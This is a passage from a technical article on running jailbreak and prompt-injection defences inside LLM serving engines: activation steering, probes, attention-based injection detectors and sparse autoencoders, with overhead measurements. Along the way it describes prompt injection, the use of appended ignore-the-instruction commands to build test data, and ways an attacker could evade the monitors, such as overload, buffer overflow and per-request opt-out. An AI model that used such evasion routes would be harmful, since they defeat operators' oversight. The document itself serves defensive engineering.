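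Inserting a HookPoint can also change the model's output. If it falls between two operations that the compiler would have fused, the GPU has to write the intermediate value to memory, which may mean rounding it from 32 bits to 16. In Qwen3-0.6B, no HookPoint changed the output when all numbers were 32-bit. In the 16-bit format more common in serving, most still had no effect, but those on the queries and keys changed the output slightly. An operator who fits a probe in one setup and runs it in another should therefore recheck its threshold.

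The same hook can receive different values in different software. Zhang and colleagues let LMSM read a layer's output in vLLM only for models where they have checked that vLLM handles the residual stream the same way as Hugging Face Transformers, which so far means only Gemma 3. A probe fitted on one version of the value and applied to another would give meaningless scores.

For most defences, though, exposure is the easier constraint to satisfy. Of the ten methods that Blum and colleagues chose to represent their survey, seven, including CAST and the unconditional refusal vector, act on the value just after a layer's MLP, which the engine computes and stores anyway. The execution constraint stops these methods in vLLM.

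### The price of eager mode

The simplest remedy is to turn off CUDA graphs. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) gives a short program that does this, as part of a tool that scans an open-weight model for signs that someone has removed or weakened its safety training. The program loads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in vLLM with `enforce_eager=True`, because its forward hook wouldn't fire with the graphs on. It then attaches the hook to layer 16 and generates one token. The hook copies the last token's hidden state to the CPU and saves it to a file.

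A CUDA graph could not replay either the copy or the save. This doesn't matter for a scanner, which runs before deployment and takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. The program also has to set an environment variable that allows what vLLM calls insecure serialisation, to send a Python function to the running engine. An operator of a public service might not want to leave that on.

In a live service, the slowdown affects every user. The table shows how much models slowed down with hooks or steering tools that prevent the engine from using its graphs.

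| Method | Model and hardware | Result compared with the normal engine |
|---|---|---|
| Python hook with an LMSM policy | Qwen3-4B, one H100 | 35% to 49% of throughput |
| NNsight, steering one layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two A100s | 154% more time between tokens |
| TransformerLens, steering one layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two A100s | 443% more time between tokens |
| EasySteer in eager mode, four steering methods | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two A100s | 18% to 44% of throughput |
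| First version of vLLM Hook, exporting every layer's hidden states | Three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | 5 to 8 times as long per token |

The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, the next three from Blum and colleagues, and the last from Yu and colleagues. All three teams were comparing these methods with their own systems, so they had no reason to make the older tools look fast. Their results are still similar in size. If the time between tokens increases by 154%, each user receives text at about 39% of the normal rate, which is within the range Zhang and colleagues found on a different model and GPU.

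Losing the graphs causes only part of the slowdown. The hook in LMSM's test sends its evidence to the CPU, which requires settings that cause a 15% to 19% slowdown by themselves. The first version of vLLM Hook also made the GPU wait while it copied hidden states to the CPU. TransformerLens, a library for research on model internals, replaces the model's code with its own version. Total throughput fell by 85% to 99.8% with TransformerLens and NNsight, a similar library, though Blum and colleagues ran TransformerLens only once. This drop is more than the longer gaps between tokens can explain, so these libraries probably also process fewer requests at a time.

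EasySteer gives the fairest estimate of what an operator would lose, because it is a steering framework built on vLLM. The four methods in that row include CAST and the unconditional refusal vector. To run them in eager mode, an operator would need roughly two to five times as many GPUs for the same traffic.

Eager mode saves some memory. With Hugging Face Transformers and Qwen3-14B on an 80-gigabyte H100, Yu and colleagues could process 183 requests at once in eager mode but only 124 with compilation. Larger batches could recover part of the lost throughput on a busy server, but each user would still wait longer for every token.

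Larger models should slow down less in eager mode, because g in the formula grows with the size of the model while c stays about the same. If each operation in the illustration took the GPU 40 microseconds instead of 10, the step would take 24 milliseconds with or without a graph, because the CPU would always stay ahead of the GPU. This advantage shrinks if the operator splits a large model across several GPUs, since each GPU then does only part of every operation.

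The best evidence for this reasoning comes from comparing prefill with decoding. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens each, using a version of DMI-Lib that falls back to Python hooks. Prefill took 22% longer than in the unmodified model, and a decoding step took 64% longer. Both phases run the same layers, but each kernel processes 128 times as many tokens in prefill, which gives the CPU more time to launch the next one. Nearly all the extra time was spent on computation rather than on copying data.

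Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on larger models, but they were testing LMSM's graph-safe version. With 32 requests in the batch, it reduced throughput by 3.6% on the four-billion-parameter model and by 0.6% to 1.4% on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. None of the three teams reports testing Python hooks on a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so the saving on the largest models is still a prediction.

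An engine can also use CUDA graphs for most of the forward pass and run eagerly only where a defence needs Python. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes "breakable" graphs that allow this without a compiler, and a hook could in principle run at a break. EasySteer has a comparable mode in vLLM for its more complex interventions, with the steering code run from Python between piecewise graphs. According to Blum and colleagues, this mode reduces throughput by up to 39% and increases the time between tokens by up to 68%. When EasySteer instead adds a single vector inside the full graph, the overhead is about as low as in Blum and colleagues' own system, where steering one layer increased the time between tokens by 1.2%.

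## Building interventions that run inside a recorded graph

A defence that adds the same vector to every hidden state needs no hook, because an operator can build the addition into the model's weights. If the defence treats requests differently, it needs extra GPU code, which the engine has to record along with the model.

### Storing a constant vector in the weights

In its last step, an MLP multiplies its intermediate values a by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, called a bias. The layer then adds the result to the residual stream. If h is the hidden state before this update, steering after the MLP gives

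h′ = h + (Wa + b) + αr = h + Wa + (b + αr)

so replacing b with b + αr has the same effect as steering. With the earlier example's r = (0.8, 0.6) and α = 1.5, the operator adds (1.2, 0.9) to the bias, and every hidden state leaving that layer moves by that amount. To steer at several layers, the operator changes the bias in each.

Many open-weight models, including Llama 3, have no bias at this point, so the operator has to add one to the model's code. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also rescale the MLP's update before adding it to the residual stream, so in those models the operator has to add the constant after the rescaling. The engine records this addition like any other part of the model, with almost no overhead. The operator can change the strength while the engine runs by overwriting the bias's values in place, because the graph reads whatever is at the recorded address.

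What a bias can't do is steer some requests and leave others alone. For request i in a batch, the operator wants

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Waᵢ + b + mᵢαr

where mᵢ is 1 if the request needs steering and 0 if it doesn't. All the requests share W and b, so no single value of b is right for both a steered and an unsteered request. With CAST, mᵢ also depends on a hidden state several layers earlier. A bias can't separate the prompt from the answer either, so it rules out steering only the answer.

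Some serving systems already let requests in one batch use slightly different weights. Punica and S-LoRA keep one shared model and give each request its own small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Blum and colleagues point out that the engine does the same calculation with every adapter and only the data changes. Defences, however, vary in what they calculate, where the calculation happens and what triggers it.

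### Turning a condition into arithmetic

Each replay of a recorded graph runs the same kernels with the same memory addresses, but the values stored at those addresses can change. A graph-safe defence therefore stores everything that varies, such as the steering vector and which requests to steer, in GPU memory allocated before recording. Custom GPU operations in the model's code read this memory on every replay.

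During decoding, a batch is a matrix H with one row for each request. If m is a column of ones and zeros, called a mask, the steering update for the whole batch is

H′ = H + m(αr)ᵀ

Suppose a batch holds three requests, the condition's threshold is 0.7, and α = 3, so αr = (2.4, 1.8). As before, the model refuses if the score along the refusal direction exceeds 3.3.

| Request | Similarity to condition vector | Mask | State before | State after | Score after |
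|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak disguised as a story | 0.80 | 1 | (2, 0.5) | (4.4, 2.3) | 4.9 |
| Question about a Python process | 0.60 | 0 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 |
| Jailbreak in translation | 0.96 | 1 | (1, 1) | (3.4, 2.8) | 4.4 |

The mask is (1, 0, 1), and the model refuses both jailbreaks and answers the question. The GPU does the same comparison, multiplication and addition for all three rows, but for the Python question it adds (0, 0). In PyTorch, the two steps might look like this:

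```python
mask.copy_(cosine(h12, c) >= theta)   # at layer 12
h15.add_(mask[:, None] * alpha_r)     # at layer 15, then at later layers
```

Both lines write their results into existing memory, and neither needs a branch on the CPU. A custom kernel could also contain its own `if` and skip the rows with a mask of 0, because the graph fixes which kernels run but not which branches they take on the data they read.

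The mask can hold strengths as well as ones and zeros. For example, TRYLOCK's classifier chooses a strength for each prompt, and the software could write that strength into m. An operator who computes a better refusal direction can copy it over the old one at the same address.

The operations have to be in place before the engine records its graphs. DMI-Lib installs its HookPoints while vLLM loads the model, and LMSM replaces the relevant module's code just after the weights load. vLLM also saves compiled code to reuse at the next start, so it could load a version compiled without the defence. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by adding LMSM's settings to the key vLLM uses to look up saved code.

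### How ORIGAMI compiles CAST

Blum and colleagues built ORIGAMI so that developers don't have to insert these operations themselves. A developer writes a short Python program that specifies whether the defence reads or writes, which value within a layer it uses, which layers it applies to, and under what condition. The eight-line program for CAST specifies one kernel that computes the similarity to the condition vector and another that adds the refusal vector.

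ORIGAMI's compiler then prepares the model as follows:

1. It uses a map of vLLM's model code to find the place that corresponds to each location in the program.
2. It inserts a call to the similarity kernel after the MLP in layer 12.
3. It inserts a call to the steering kernel after the MLP in each of layers 15 to 23.
4. It gives these kernels a shared area of GPU memory, separate from that of any other defence.

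vLLM then records its graphs with these calls included. On each replay, the similarity kernel writes a flag for every token to the shared memory, and the steering kernels read the flag a few layers later to decide whether to add the refusal vector. The flag never leaves the GPU.

The kernels also read a table that ORIGAMI fills in before each pass, with one bit for each combination of request and defence. Through this table, a request's settings can exclude it from a defence. An operator using ORIGAMI against jailbreaks would have to control those settings, since an attacker would otherwise opt out.

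This design differs slightly from the CAST that Lee and colleagues published, which tests the prompt once and then steers every token of the answer. In ORIGAMI, each flag applies to a single token, so the test appears to run again on each token the model writes. An answer to a flagged prompt might then be steered at some tokens and not others. The test could also catch an answer that turns harmful after a prompt that looked safe. The published results on how many jailbreaks CAST blocks may therefore not apply to the compiled version.

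Blum and colleagues mainly tested speed. ORIGAMI's output without steering matched vLLM's token for token, and the unconditional refusal vector had its intended effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For models with no published steering vector, they used random numbers, which take the GPU as long to add as a real vector.

They ran nine methods, one at a time, on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters, with enough requests to keep the GPUs full. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. The unconditional refusal vector, which ORIGAMI adds at every layer, caused the largest slowdown, although an operator could instead store that vector in the weights. CAST caused a smaller slowdown because it writes at only about a quarter of the layers, and a probe at one layer caused one of the smallest. In a separate comparison of four methods on the Llama model, including CAST and the refusal vector, throughput fell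 by at most 6% and the time between tokens rose by at most 8%.

Speed differences of a fraction of a percent probably mean little. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some of the methods than with none. The team traced this to a change in how data was aligned in memory.

### What EasySteer runs in the graph

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer to steer many kinds of model in vLLM without rewriting each one. It keeps a list of the layer names that models use and wraps each matching layer in code that changes its output. An operator can limit steering to particular tokens, positions or phases of generation, and apply several vectors at once.

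They tested it on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table, calculated from their figures, shows throughput for batches of requests as a share of vLLM's throughput without steering.

| Steering | Answers of up to 128 tokens | Answers of up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 90% | 96% |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 88% | 94% |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 81% | 91% |

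These losses look small next to the 56% to 82% that Blum and colleagues measured for EasySteer in eager mode. The difference may come from the baseline. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as "native vLLM" and don't say whether it used CUDA graphs.

The unsteered vLLM baseline appears to have run without a recorded graph. With one request at a time, it produced about 68 tokens per second, or one every 14.7 milliseconds. The model's weights take up about 3 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, and the Nvidia A6000 used in the test can read that much memory in about 4 milliseconds. Most of each step therefore went to something other than reading the weights, as happens when a GPU waits for the CPU to launch kernels.

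The software's history also supports this, since Blum and colleagues cite EasySteer's in-graph mode as a 2026 addition to the code. If only the baseline had used graphs, a model this small should have lost far more than 4% to 19% with steering. So both probably ran in eager mode, and the table would then show the overhead steering adds to an engine that is already slow.

Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering libraries, pyreft and repeng. Both older libraries run on Hugging Face Transformers with fixed-size batches, so much of the speedup probably comes from vLLM itself.

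With a single vector, the newer in-graph mode is about as fast as ORIGAMI, but according to Blum and colleagues it can't run probes or conditional steering. More complex interventions have to use the much slower split mode.

SGLang's breakable graphs offer a similar fallback. The SGLang project reports that this method runs prefill 1.70 times as fast as eager mode and builds the prefill graphs 3.8 to 5.2 times as fast as a version that relies on a compiler to find the breaks. These figures don't include a jailbreak defence. A defence that needed Python at several layers would add a pause at each of those layers in every decoding step.

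### Copying activations out of the graph

vLLM Hook began as a set of ordinary PyTorch hooks. In version 0, the plug-in replaced part of vLLM's GPU software with its own version, and its hooks worked only in eager mode. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, a presentation of that version, report that a steering demonstration on Phi-3-mini took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, compared with 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers.

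Yu and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown for the same version. The first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive as in plain vLLM, even at one request per second. But they copied every layer's hidden states to the CPU, whereas Ko and Chen's demonstration changed activations on the GPU. Ko and Chen also don't say whether their unsteered run used CUDA graphs. If it didn't, their comparison leaves out the largest slowdown from using hooks.

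Version 1, which Ko and colleagues describe in a report dated 4 November 2026, sets aside fixed buffers for each layer and records its operations in the graph by default. It comes with three components. One captures hidden states, another captures attention queries and keys, and the third steers the model. A request can override the steering vector, its strength and its layers. Ko and colleagues call the decoding overhead "small" but give no figure.

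None of the three components steers based on a state that another has captured, so CAST would need a new component. Probes run on the captured states in a separate analysis step after the model's pass. An operator would have to write the code that holds back a response until this analysis finishes.

DMI-Lib, from Yu and colleagues, only exports activations. Copying to the CPU is slow, so it splits the work:

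1. When the model reaches a HookPoint, a recorded kernel copies the value into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the software reuses from the beginning once it reaches the end.
2. The kernel then writes a short note of where the value is and how long it is.
3. A separate CPU thread watches for these notes and copies the values to the CPU in groups while the GPU continues with the model.
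4. The CPU matches each value with its request, layer and token.

On Qwen3-1.7B, this added 1.4% to prefill and 5.1% to a decoding step, far less than the version that uses Python hooks. When Yu and colleagues ran whole sets of prompts in Hugging Face Transformers with seven HookPoints in every layer, the overhead was 0.4% to 6.8%. With requests arriving over time in vLLM, the overhead averaged about 6%.

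The connection between the GPU and the CPU limits how fast activations can be exported. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes in a 16-bit format, so exporting it from all 32 layers of a model takes about 262 kilobytes per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 2.6 gigabytes per second. Prefill produces activations much faster than decoding, and exporting more than hidden states adds to the load. In a prefill-only test with 325 active HookPoints, including some for attention, processing took about seven to eight times as long as normal.

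DMI-Lib can keep the model running under such a load by skipping some requests. In one test this reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. DMI-Lib selects requests the same way a steering mask does, with a list in fixed memory that sets which rows the kernel copies. Skipping requests may be acceptable for research, but in a jailbreak defence it leaves those requests unmonitored. An attacker could also try to cause the overload by sending many long prompts.

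Exported activations also arrive too late to steer the forward pass that produced them. A monitor on the CPU can still use them to stop the response a little later, and Yu and colleagues suggest this as one use of their library.

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar tool, vLLM-Lens, by Cooney and Black. Zhang and colleagues group it with vLLM Hook and DMI-Lib as software that captures activations and matches them to the right request, but isn't itself a defence. They don't report how fast vLLM-Lens is.

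### Making the decision on the GPU

A probe reduces a hidden state of 8,192 bytes to a score of perhaps four bytes, so computing the score on the GPU, where the state already is, means moving much less data. LMSM does this in three steps for every token. First, a custom operation inside the recorded graph copies the activations that the policy needs into a fixed buffer. After the pass, a single kernel computes the scores and updates the record for each request. If a rule fires and the policy ends the response, the kernel then sets the next token to the end-of-text token. The CPU receives the decision later, while the GPU is already working on the next token.

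The capture operation also protects against hooks that stop working without an error. Along with the activations, it writes the current step number to a second buffer. If the operation doesn't run, the buffer still holds an old number, and the evaluation kernel detects the mismatch. LMSM then treats the evaluation as failed and returns a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the capture operation for 384 requests and dropping one observation for another 32. LMSM refused all 416. It also refused to start in each of 11 configurations it doesn't support.

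In the overhead tests, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B generated exactly 256 tokens per request, in batches of 1, 32 and 128. LMSM evaluated its rules without acting on them, so that it and vLLM did the same amount of work. LMSM's throughput was at least 96.4% of vLLM's with every policy, whether the policy used probes or sparse features. Throughput was far lower when the CPU evaluated the sparse features.

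LMSM doesn't steer. Zhang and colleagues think it could, but warn that steering changes the activations other rules read and could hide evidence of a jailbreak from those rules. An operator who combined steering with a probe would have to capture the activations the probe reads before the steering took effect, or fit the probe to steered activations.

The table compares the systems by what they can do inside the graph.

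| System | Read | Steer | Steer on a condition | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.84% of throughput on average |
| EasySteer, in-graph mode | No | One vector | No | About the same as ORIGAMI |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Yes | Yes | Not with the components supplied | "Small", with no figure |
| DMI-Lib | Yes | No | No | 0.4% to 6.8% offline, about 6% in live serving |
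| LMSM | Yes, and it can stop a response | No | No | At most 3.6% of throughput |

Every figure except EasySteer's comes from the team that built the system. The teams also used different models, GPUs and versions of vLLM, so the table can't show whether ORIGAMI is faster than LMSM. The gap between all of these systems and Python hooks is much larger than the differences among the systems, and three separate teams found that gap.

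### Switching a defence on and off

An operator may want to turn off a defence that has started refusing harmless requests, or turn on a stricter one during a wave of attacks. A mask of zeros stops the steering, but the kernels still take time to run. Removing them from the graph normally requires a restart, which takes 28 to 60 seconds.

ORIGAMI avoids both problems. Each kernel in a CUDA graph is a separate node, and Nvidia's software lets a program disable individual nodes without recording the graph again. ORIGAMI keeps a list of the nodes that belong to each defence. When an operator switches a defence off, ORIGAMI disables its nodes between two passes, and it enables them again when the operator switches the defence back on. If the model is spread over several GPUs, ORIGAMI makes the same change on all of them.

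Blum and colleagues tested this by running six methods together on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and turning one off every 200 seconds while the engine went on answering requests. Throughput rose from 6,815 to 7,435 tokens per second, which matched plain vLLM. By these figures, running all six had reduced throughput by about 8%, though elsewhere the paper gives 9.7%.

The paper also gives the switching time inconsistently, as microseconds and as about a thousand times faster than a restart, which would be 28 to 60 milliseconds. Either would be short enough for an operator to switch defences during normal service.

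This makes it practical to keep a compute-heavy defence in the graph and leave it off until needed. But the operator has to include it when the engine starts, because ORIGAMI can't enable a kernel that the engine never recorded. A newly written defence therefore still requires a restart. The operator can load new vectors and thresholds without restarting if they fit in the memory already set aside.

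### What still needs manual work

For each new architecture, a developer has to mark the places in the model's code where ORIGAMI can insert its kernels. Blum and colleagues found this fairly easy. EasySteer needs less work because its wrapper acts only on a layer's output and has to recognise only the layer's name, but it can't reach values inside the layer the way ORIGAMI can.

Engines also change quickly. Blum and colleagues built on vLLM 0.11, Yu and colleagues on 0.17 and Zhang and colleagues on 0.19, so an operator can't simply install all three systems together. Blum and colleagues expect ORIGAMI could move to SGLang without fundamental changes, but they haven't moved it. LMSM doesn't support speculative decoding or models split over several GPUs, so it can't be used in many large deployments. ORIGAMI and DMI-Lib work with split models.

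A defence that needs a value from the middle of a fused calculation splits the fused kernel in two. ORIGAMI can disable the defence's own kernel later, but it can't yet restore the fused kernel, so the defence slows the model a little even when it is off. CAST and the refusal vector avoid this problem because they act after the MLP.

ORIGAMI checks that a program passes the right kinds of input to each kernel, but it doesn't check whether an operator's custom kernel is safe to record in a graph. If the kernel waits for the CPU, the recording fails and the operator will notice. But if it keeps using an old address, it may run without any error and apply an outdated vector. ORIGAMI also doesn't strictly separate the memory of different defences, so a faulty kernel could overwrite another defence's flags.

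LMSM's step number wouldn't catch every such fault, because it shows that the capture ran, not that it copied the right value. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran 128 requests through both their GPU code and a simpler version that evaluates the rules on the CPU, and the decisions agreed every time. An operator can test a new kernel similarly by running the same prompts through the recorded graph and in eager mode, then comparing the hidden states just after the intervention. Small differences from rounding are normal, but a missing steering vector would cause a difference of about αr.

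## Defences that need attention scores, sparse features or expert routing

Most of the defences described so far read or change a hidden state, which the engine has to compute and store anyway. Others need values that are harder to get, such as attention scores or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The engine never stores attention scores, and the features take up memory that would otherwise hold users' requests.

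### Detecting an attack from attention scores

Each layer's attention has several heads, and each head computes its own scores. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses these scores to look for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads for its user, such as an email it has to summarise.

The detector relies on the finding that, during an injection, some attention heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the hidden one. It measures this shift at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. For each head, A(I) is the sum of the attention scores from that token to the tokens of the user's instruction.

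To find the heads that respond to injections, the team told a model to say a random word and gave it 30 generated sentences as data. They then added a command to ignore the instruction to each sentence. They kept a head if

μ − 4σ > μ′ + 4σ′

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of A(I) for the original sentences, and μ′ and σ′ are those for the altered ones. The focus score is the average of A(I) over these heads, and the detector rejects a prompt if its focus score is too low.

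Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on the kind of text that software agents read. They also built a variant, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight of roughly

w = (μ′ − μ)/(σ² + σ′²)

so that heads that separate attacks from harmless text more reliably count for more. The table shows AUROC averaged over five models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Synthetic" means that the detector was set up with the generated sentences, and "matched" means that it was set up with examples from the same dataset as the test.

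| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | AttnDA, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (long tool outputs) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker does little better than guessing, even with matched examples. One reason may be that attention heads behave differently there. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, rather than less. Attention Tracker discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them. But AttnDA needs examples from AgentDojo to do well on it, and Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 in total.

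Attention scores may still be worth the effort of extracting them. When Kawasaki and Lee trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75, while a linear classifier on hidden states averaged 0.58. That classifier used the last layer, though, and a middle layer might have worked better.

Attention scores can also help detect jailbreaks. Blum and colleagues implemented a detector based on a 2025 study by Ben-Tov and colleagues, who describe universal jailbreak suffixes as "strong attention hijackers".

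### How FlashAttention avoids storing the scores

Hung and colleagues' focus score comes "for free", as they put it, only if the software keeps the attention scores that the model computes anyway. FlashAttention doesn't keep them.

For one query, let s be the raw score of a key, meaning the product of the query and the key divided by √d. The attention score p of that key is

p = eˢ / ℓ

where ℓ is the sum of eˢ over all the keys. The head's output is the sum of each value v multiplied by its p. It might seem that the GPU has to compute every p before it can add up the values, but the division can wait. FlashAttention goes through the keys in blocks and keeps two running totals:

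ℓ ← ℓ + Σ eˢ

o ← o + Σ eˢv

After the last block, the output is o/ℓ. The kernel never computes the individual attention scores, and it discards each block's raw scores once it has added them to the totals. (The real kernel also subtracts the largest raw score so far from every exponent, which keeps the numbers from overflowing, and rescales the totals when that maximum rises.)

Not storing attention scores saves a lot of memory. Each head has a score for every pair of tokens, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096², or about 16.8 million, scores per head, although about half are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total, so a full set of scores in a 16-bit format would take about 34 gigabytes.

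### Recomputing the scores or storing them all

The engine does compute queries and keys, so an operator can save them and calculate the attention scores afterwards. Ko and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Attention Tracker, do this in their vLLM Hook plug-in. Their configuration for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 heads in 13 layers. The plug-in saves the queries and keys for these heads, and a separate analysis step computes the focus score.

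Attention Tracker needs only the last token's scores, so vLLM Hook has a setting that saves only the last token's query. For a 4,096-token prompt, this reduces the number of scores per head from 16.8 million to 4,096. The calculation needs a key for every token, so the keys take up more space than the query. If a key has 128 numbers in a 16-bit format, the keys for this prompt take up about a megabyte per head, or at most 43 megabytes for all 41 heads. Many models need less because several heads share the same keys.

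As with probes in vLLM Hook, the operator has to hold back the answer until the analysis finishes. Yu and colleagues found that reading the queries and keys can also change the model's output slightly.

A simpler way is to replace FlashAttention with a routine that writes every attention score to memory. Researchers call this eager attention, which is different from eager mode. Kawasaki and Lee found that it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, while their classifier on hidden states needed 2.2 gigabytes. The extra memory grows with the square of the input length, so an input twice as long would need about 32 gigabytes more than the model alone.

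The method needs so much memory that Kawasaki and Lee could test only two of AgentDojo's sets of tasks on their GPUs, which is why they had so few examples. A server that handles many long prompts at once has even less memory to spare. They suggest computing only the last token's row of attention scores, but they haven't built this.

### Keeping the large scores with FlashInspect

Blum and colleagues changed the attention kernel. Their version, FlashInspect, does the same calculation as FlashAttention but also keeps a list of the scores that reach a threshold τ.

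The kernel can't compute a key's final share of the total until it has gone through all the keys. After each block, it can only compare eˢ with the total so far, ℓ. But ℓ never falls, so a key's share can't grow as the kernel reads more keys. A key whose share is already below τ will stay below it, so the kernel can safely leave it out.

Suppose that τ = 0.1 and a query has four keys in two blocks:

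| Key | Block | eˢ | Share when the kernel reads it | Kept at first? | Final score | In the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | Yes | 6/40 = 0.15 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | Yes | 2/40 = 0.05 | No |
| C | 2 | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 | Yes | 30/40 = 0.75 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2/40 = 0.05 | No | 2/40 = 0.05 | No |

B looks important after the first block only because the kernel hasn't processed C yet. After the attention kernel finishes, a second kernel computes the final scores of A, B and C and removes B.

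A recorded graph needs memory of a fixed size, so the engine must know in advance how long the list can get. The final scores for one query add up to 1, which means that at most 1/τ of them can reach τ. For N tokens, the output has at most

N × ⌊1/τ⌋

entries per head and layer, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 0.1 and 4,096 tokens, this is 40,960 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full table.

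The list of candidates can be longer than that before the second kernel shortens it, because it still contains keys like B. Blum and colleagues allow 16 times as much space, which is 655,360 entries in this example. If that isn't enough, the kernel marks the request's output as incomplete. Blum and colleagues never saw this happen, but an attacker might be able to cause it with a prompt in which each block attracts more attention than the one before. A defence should therefore treat an incomplete list as a failed check and not as evidence that the prompt is safe.

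Blum and colleagues measured the slowdown on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts of about 16,000 tokens and answers of about 2,000. FlashInspect increased the time between tokens by 4.9% and reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing the attention scores increased the time between tokens by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%. Recomputation should slow inference less for a detector like Attention Tracker, because it needs only one row of scores per prompt and none during decoding.

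FlashInspect also doesn't suit Attention Tracker well, because A(I) can be a sum of many small scores. If an instruction has 50 tokens that each score 0.01, A(I) is 0.5, but with τ = 0.1 FlashInspect would list none of those scores. Lowering τ to 0.01 would capture them but make the list ten times as long. Blum and colleagues expect that the kernel could instead record all the scores at chosen positions without structural changes, but they haven't tested this.

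### What a sparse autoencoder costs

An SAE needs only a hidden state, which is easy to get. The difficulty is its size. To find the value f of each feature, the encoder computes

f = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, σ is an activation function, and every feature has its own w and b. The transcoder that Zhang and colleagues used with Qwen3-4B works in the same way. It has 163,840 features, and the model's hidden states have 2,560 numbers, so computing every feature takes about 419 million multiplications per token. This is roughly a tenth of what the model itself needs, for a single layer.

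Blum and colleagues measured how much complete SAEs slow inference in four models. An SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. The lighter defences they tested reduced throughput by less than 2% on average.

Some of this slowdown comes from the memory that the SAEs take up. The engine stores the KV cache in the GPU memory left over after loading the model, and the size of the cache limits how many requests the engine can process at once. When Blum and colleagues ran five SAEs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on four GPUs, the SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, which reduced the number of long requests the engine could process at once from about 50 to about 35.

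### Computing only the features that a rule names

LMSM avoids most of this work because its transcoder rules use only 15 features. When the engine starts, LMSM copies only those features' weights, which cuts multiplications per token from 419 million to 38,400. It does the same with the SAE for Gemma-3-4B, which is why neither set of rules reduces throughput much.

The method works if each feature's value depends only on its own w and b. This is true of the activation functions ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and JumpReLU, which replaces everything below a threshold with zero. The selected features then have the same values as in the full encoder, apart from rounding.

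Computing only the features that a rule refers to doesn't work for TopK encoders, which keep the k largest values and set all the others to zero. Suppose that k = 2 and a rule refers to a feature with a value of 3. The feature keeps its value if the other values are 5 and 1, but becomes 0 if they are 5 and 4. The software therefore has to compute every feature to get the correct value for one.

Zhang and colleagues run TopK encoders on the CPU, computing all the features and then picking out the named ones. This is likely to be very slow, as moving their other encoders' features to the CPU was. A GPU could also run a complete TopK encoder inside a recorded graph, because k is fixed, but this would add the full overhead of an SAE.

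An operator could instead skip the TopK step and compare w·h + b directly with a threshold. The rule would then be a linear probe with weights taken from the SAE. It would sometimes fire on features that TopK would have set to zero, so the operator would need to choose new thresholds and repeat the tests for false refusals.

### Returning memory to the cache

Some uses, such as looking for features that respond to a new kind of jailbreak, need the complete SAE. An operator may want to run it only occasionally and use its memory for requests the rest of the time. But a recorded graph always reads from the same addresses, so the engine can't simply delete the SAE and later load it at a different address.

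ORIGAMI gets around this by separating addresses from physical memory. When the engine starts, ORIGAMI reserves a range of addresses for each layer's cache that is larger than the memory it has available. When an operator switches the SAE off, ORIGAMI does the following:

1. It copies the SAE's weights to the CPU's memory.
2. It detaches the physical GPU memory from the SAE's addresses.
3. It attaches that memory to the unused addresses at the end of each layer's cache.
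4. It tells the engine that new cache blocks are available.

The SAE's memory addresses stay reserved, so the graph remains valid. To switch the SAE on again, ORIGAMI first interrupts enough requests to free the space, choosing the newest because they have the least work to repeat. It moves the remaining requests' cached data together so that the freed memory is in one block, then takes that memory back and restores the weights.

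In the test with the 70-billion-parameter model, switching off the SAEs' kernels increased the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning their memory to the cache increased it by a further 20%, so the lost memory had slowed the system more than the extra computation. When Blum and colleagues switched the SAEs on again, ORIGAMI interrupted 15 requests, whereas a simpler method would have interrupted all of them. These gains come only while the SAEs are off, so they don't help an operator who wants to check every request.

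### Changing one attention head

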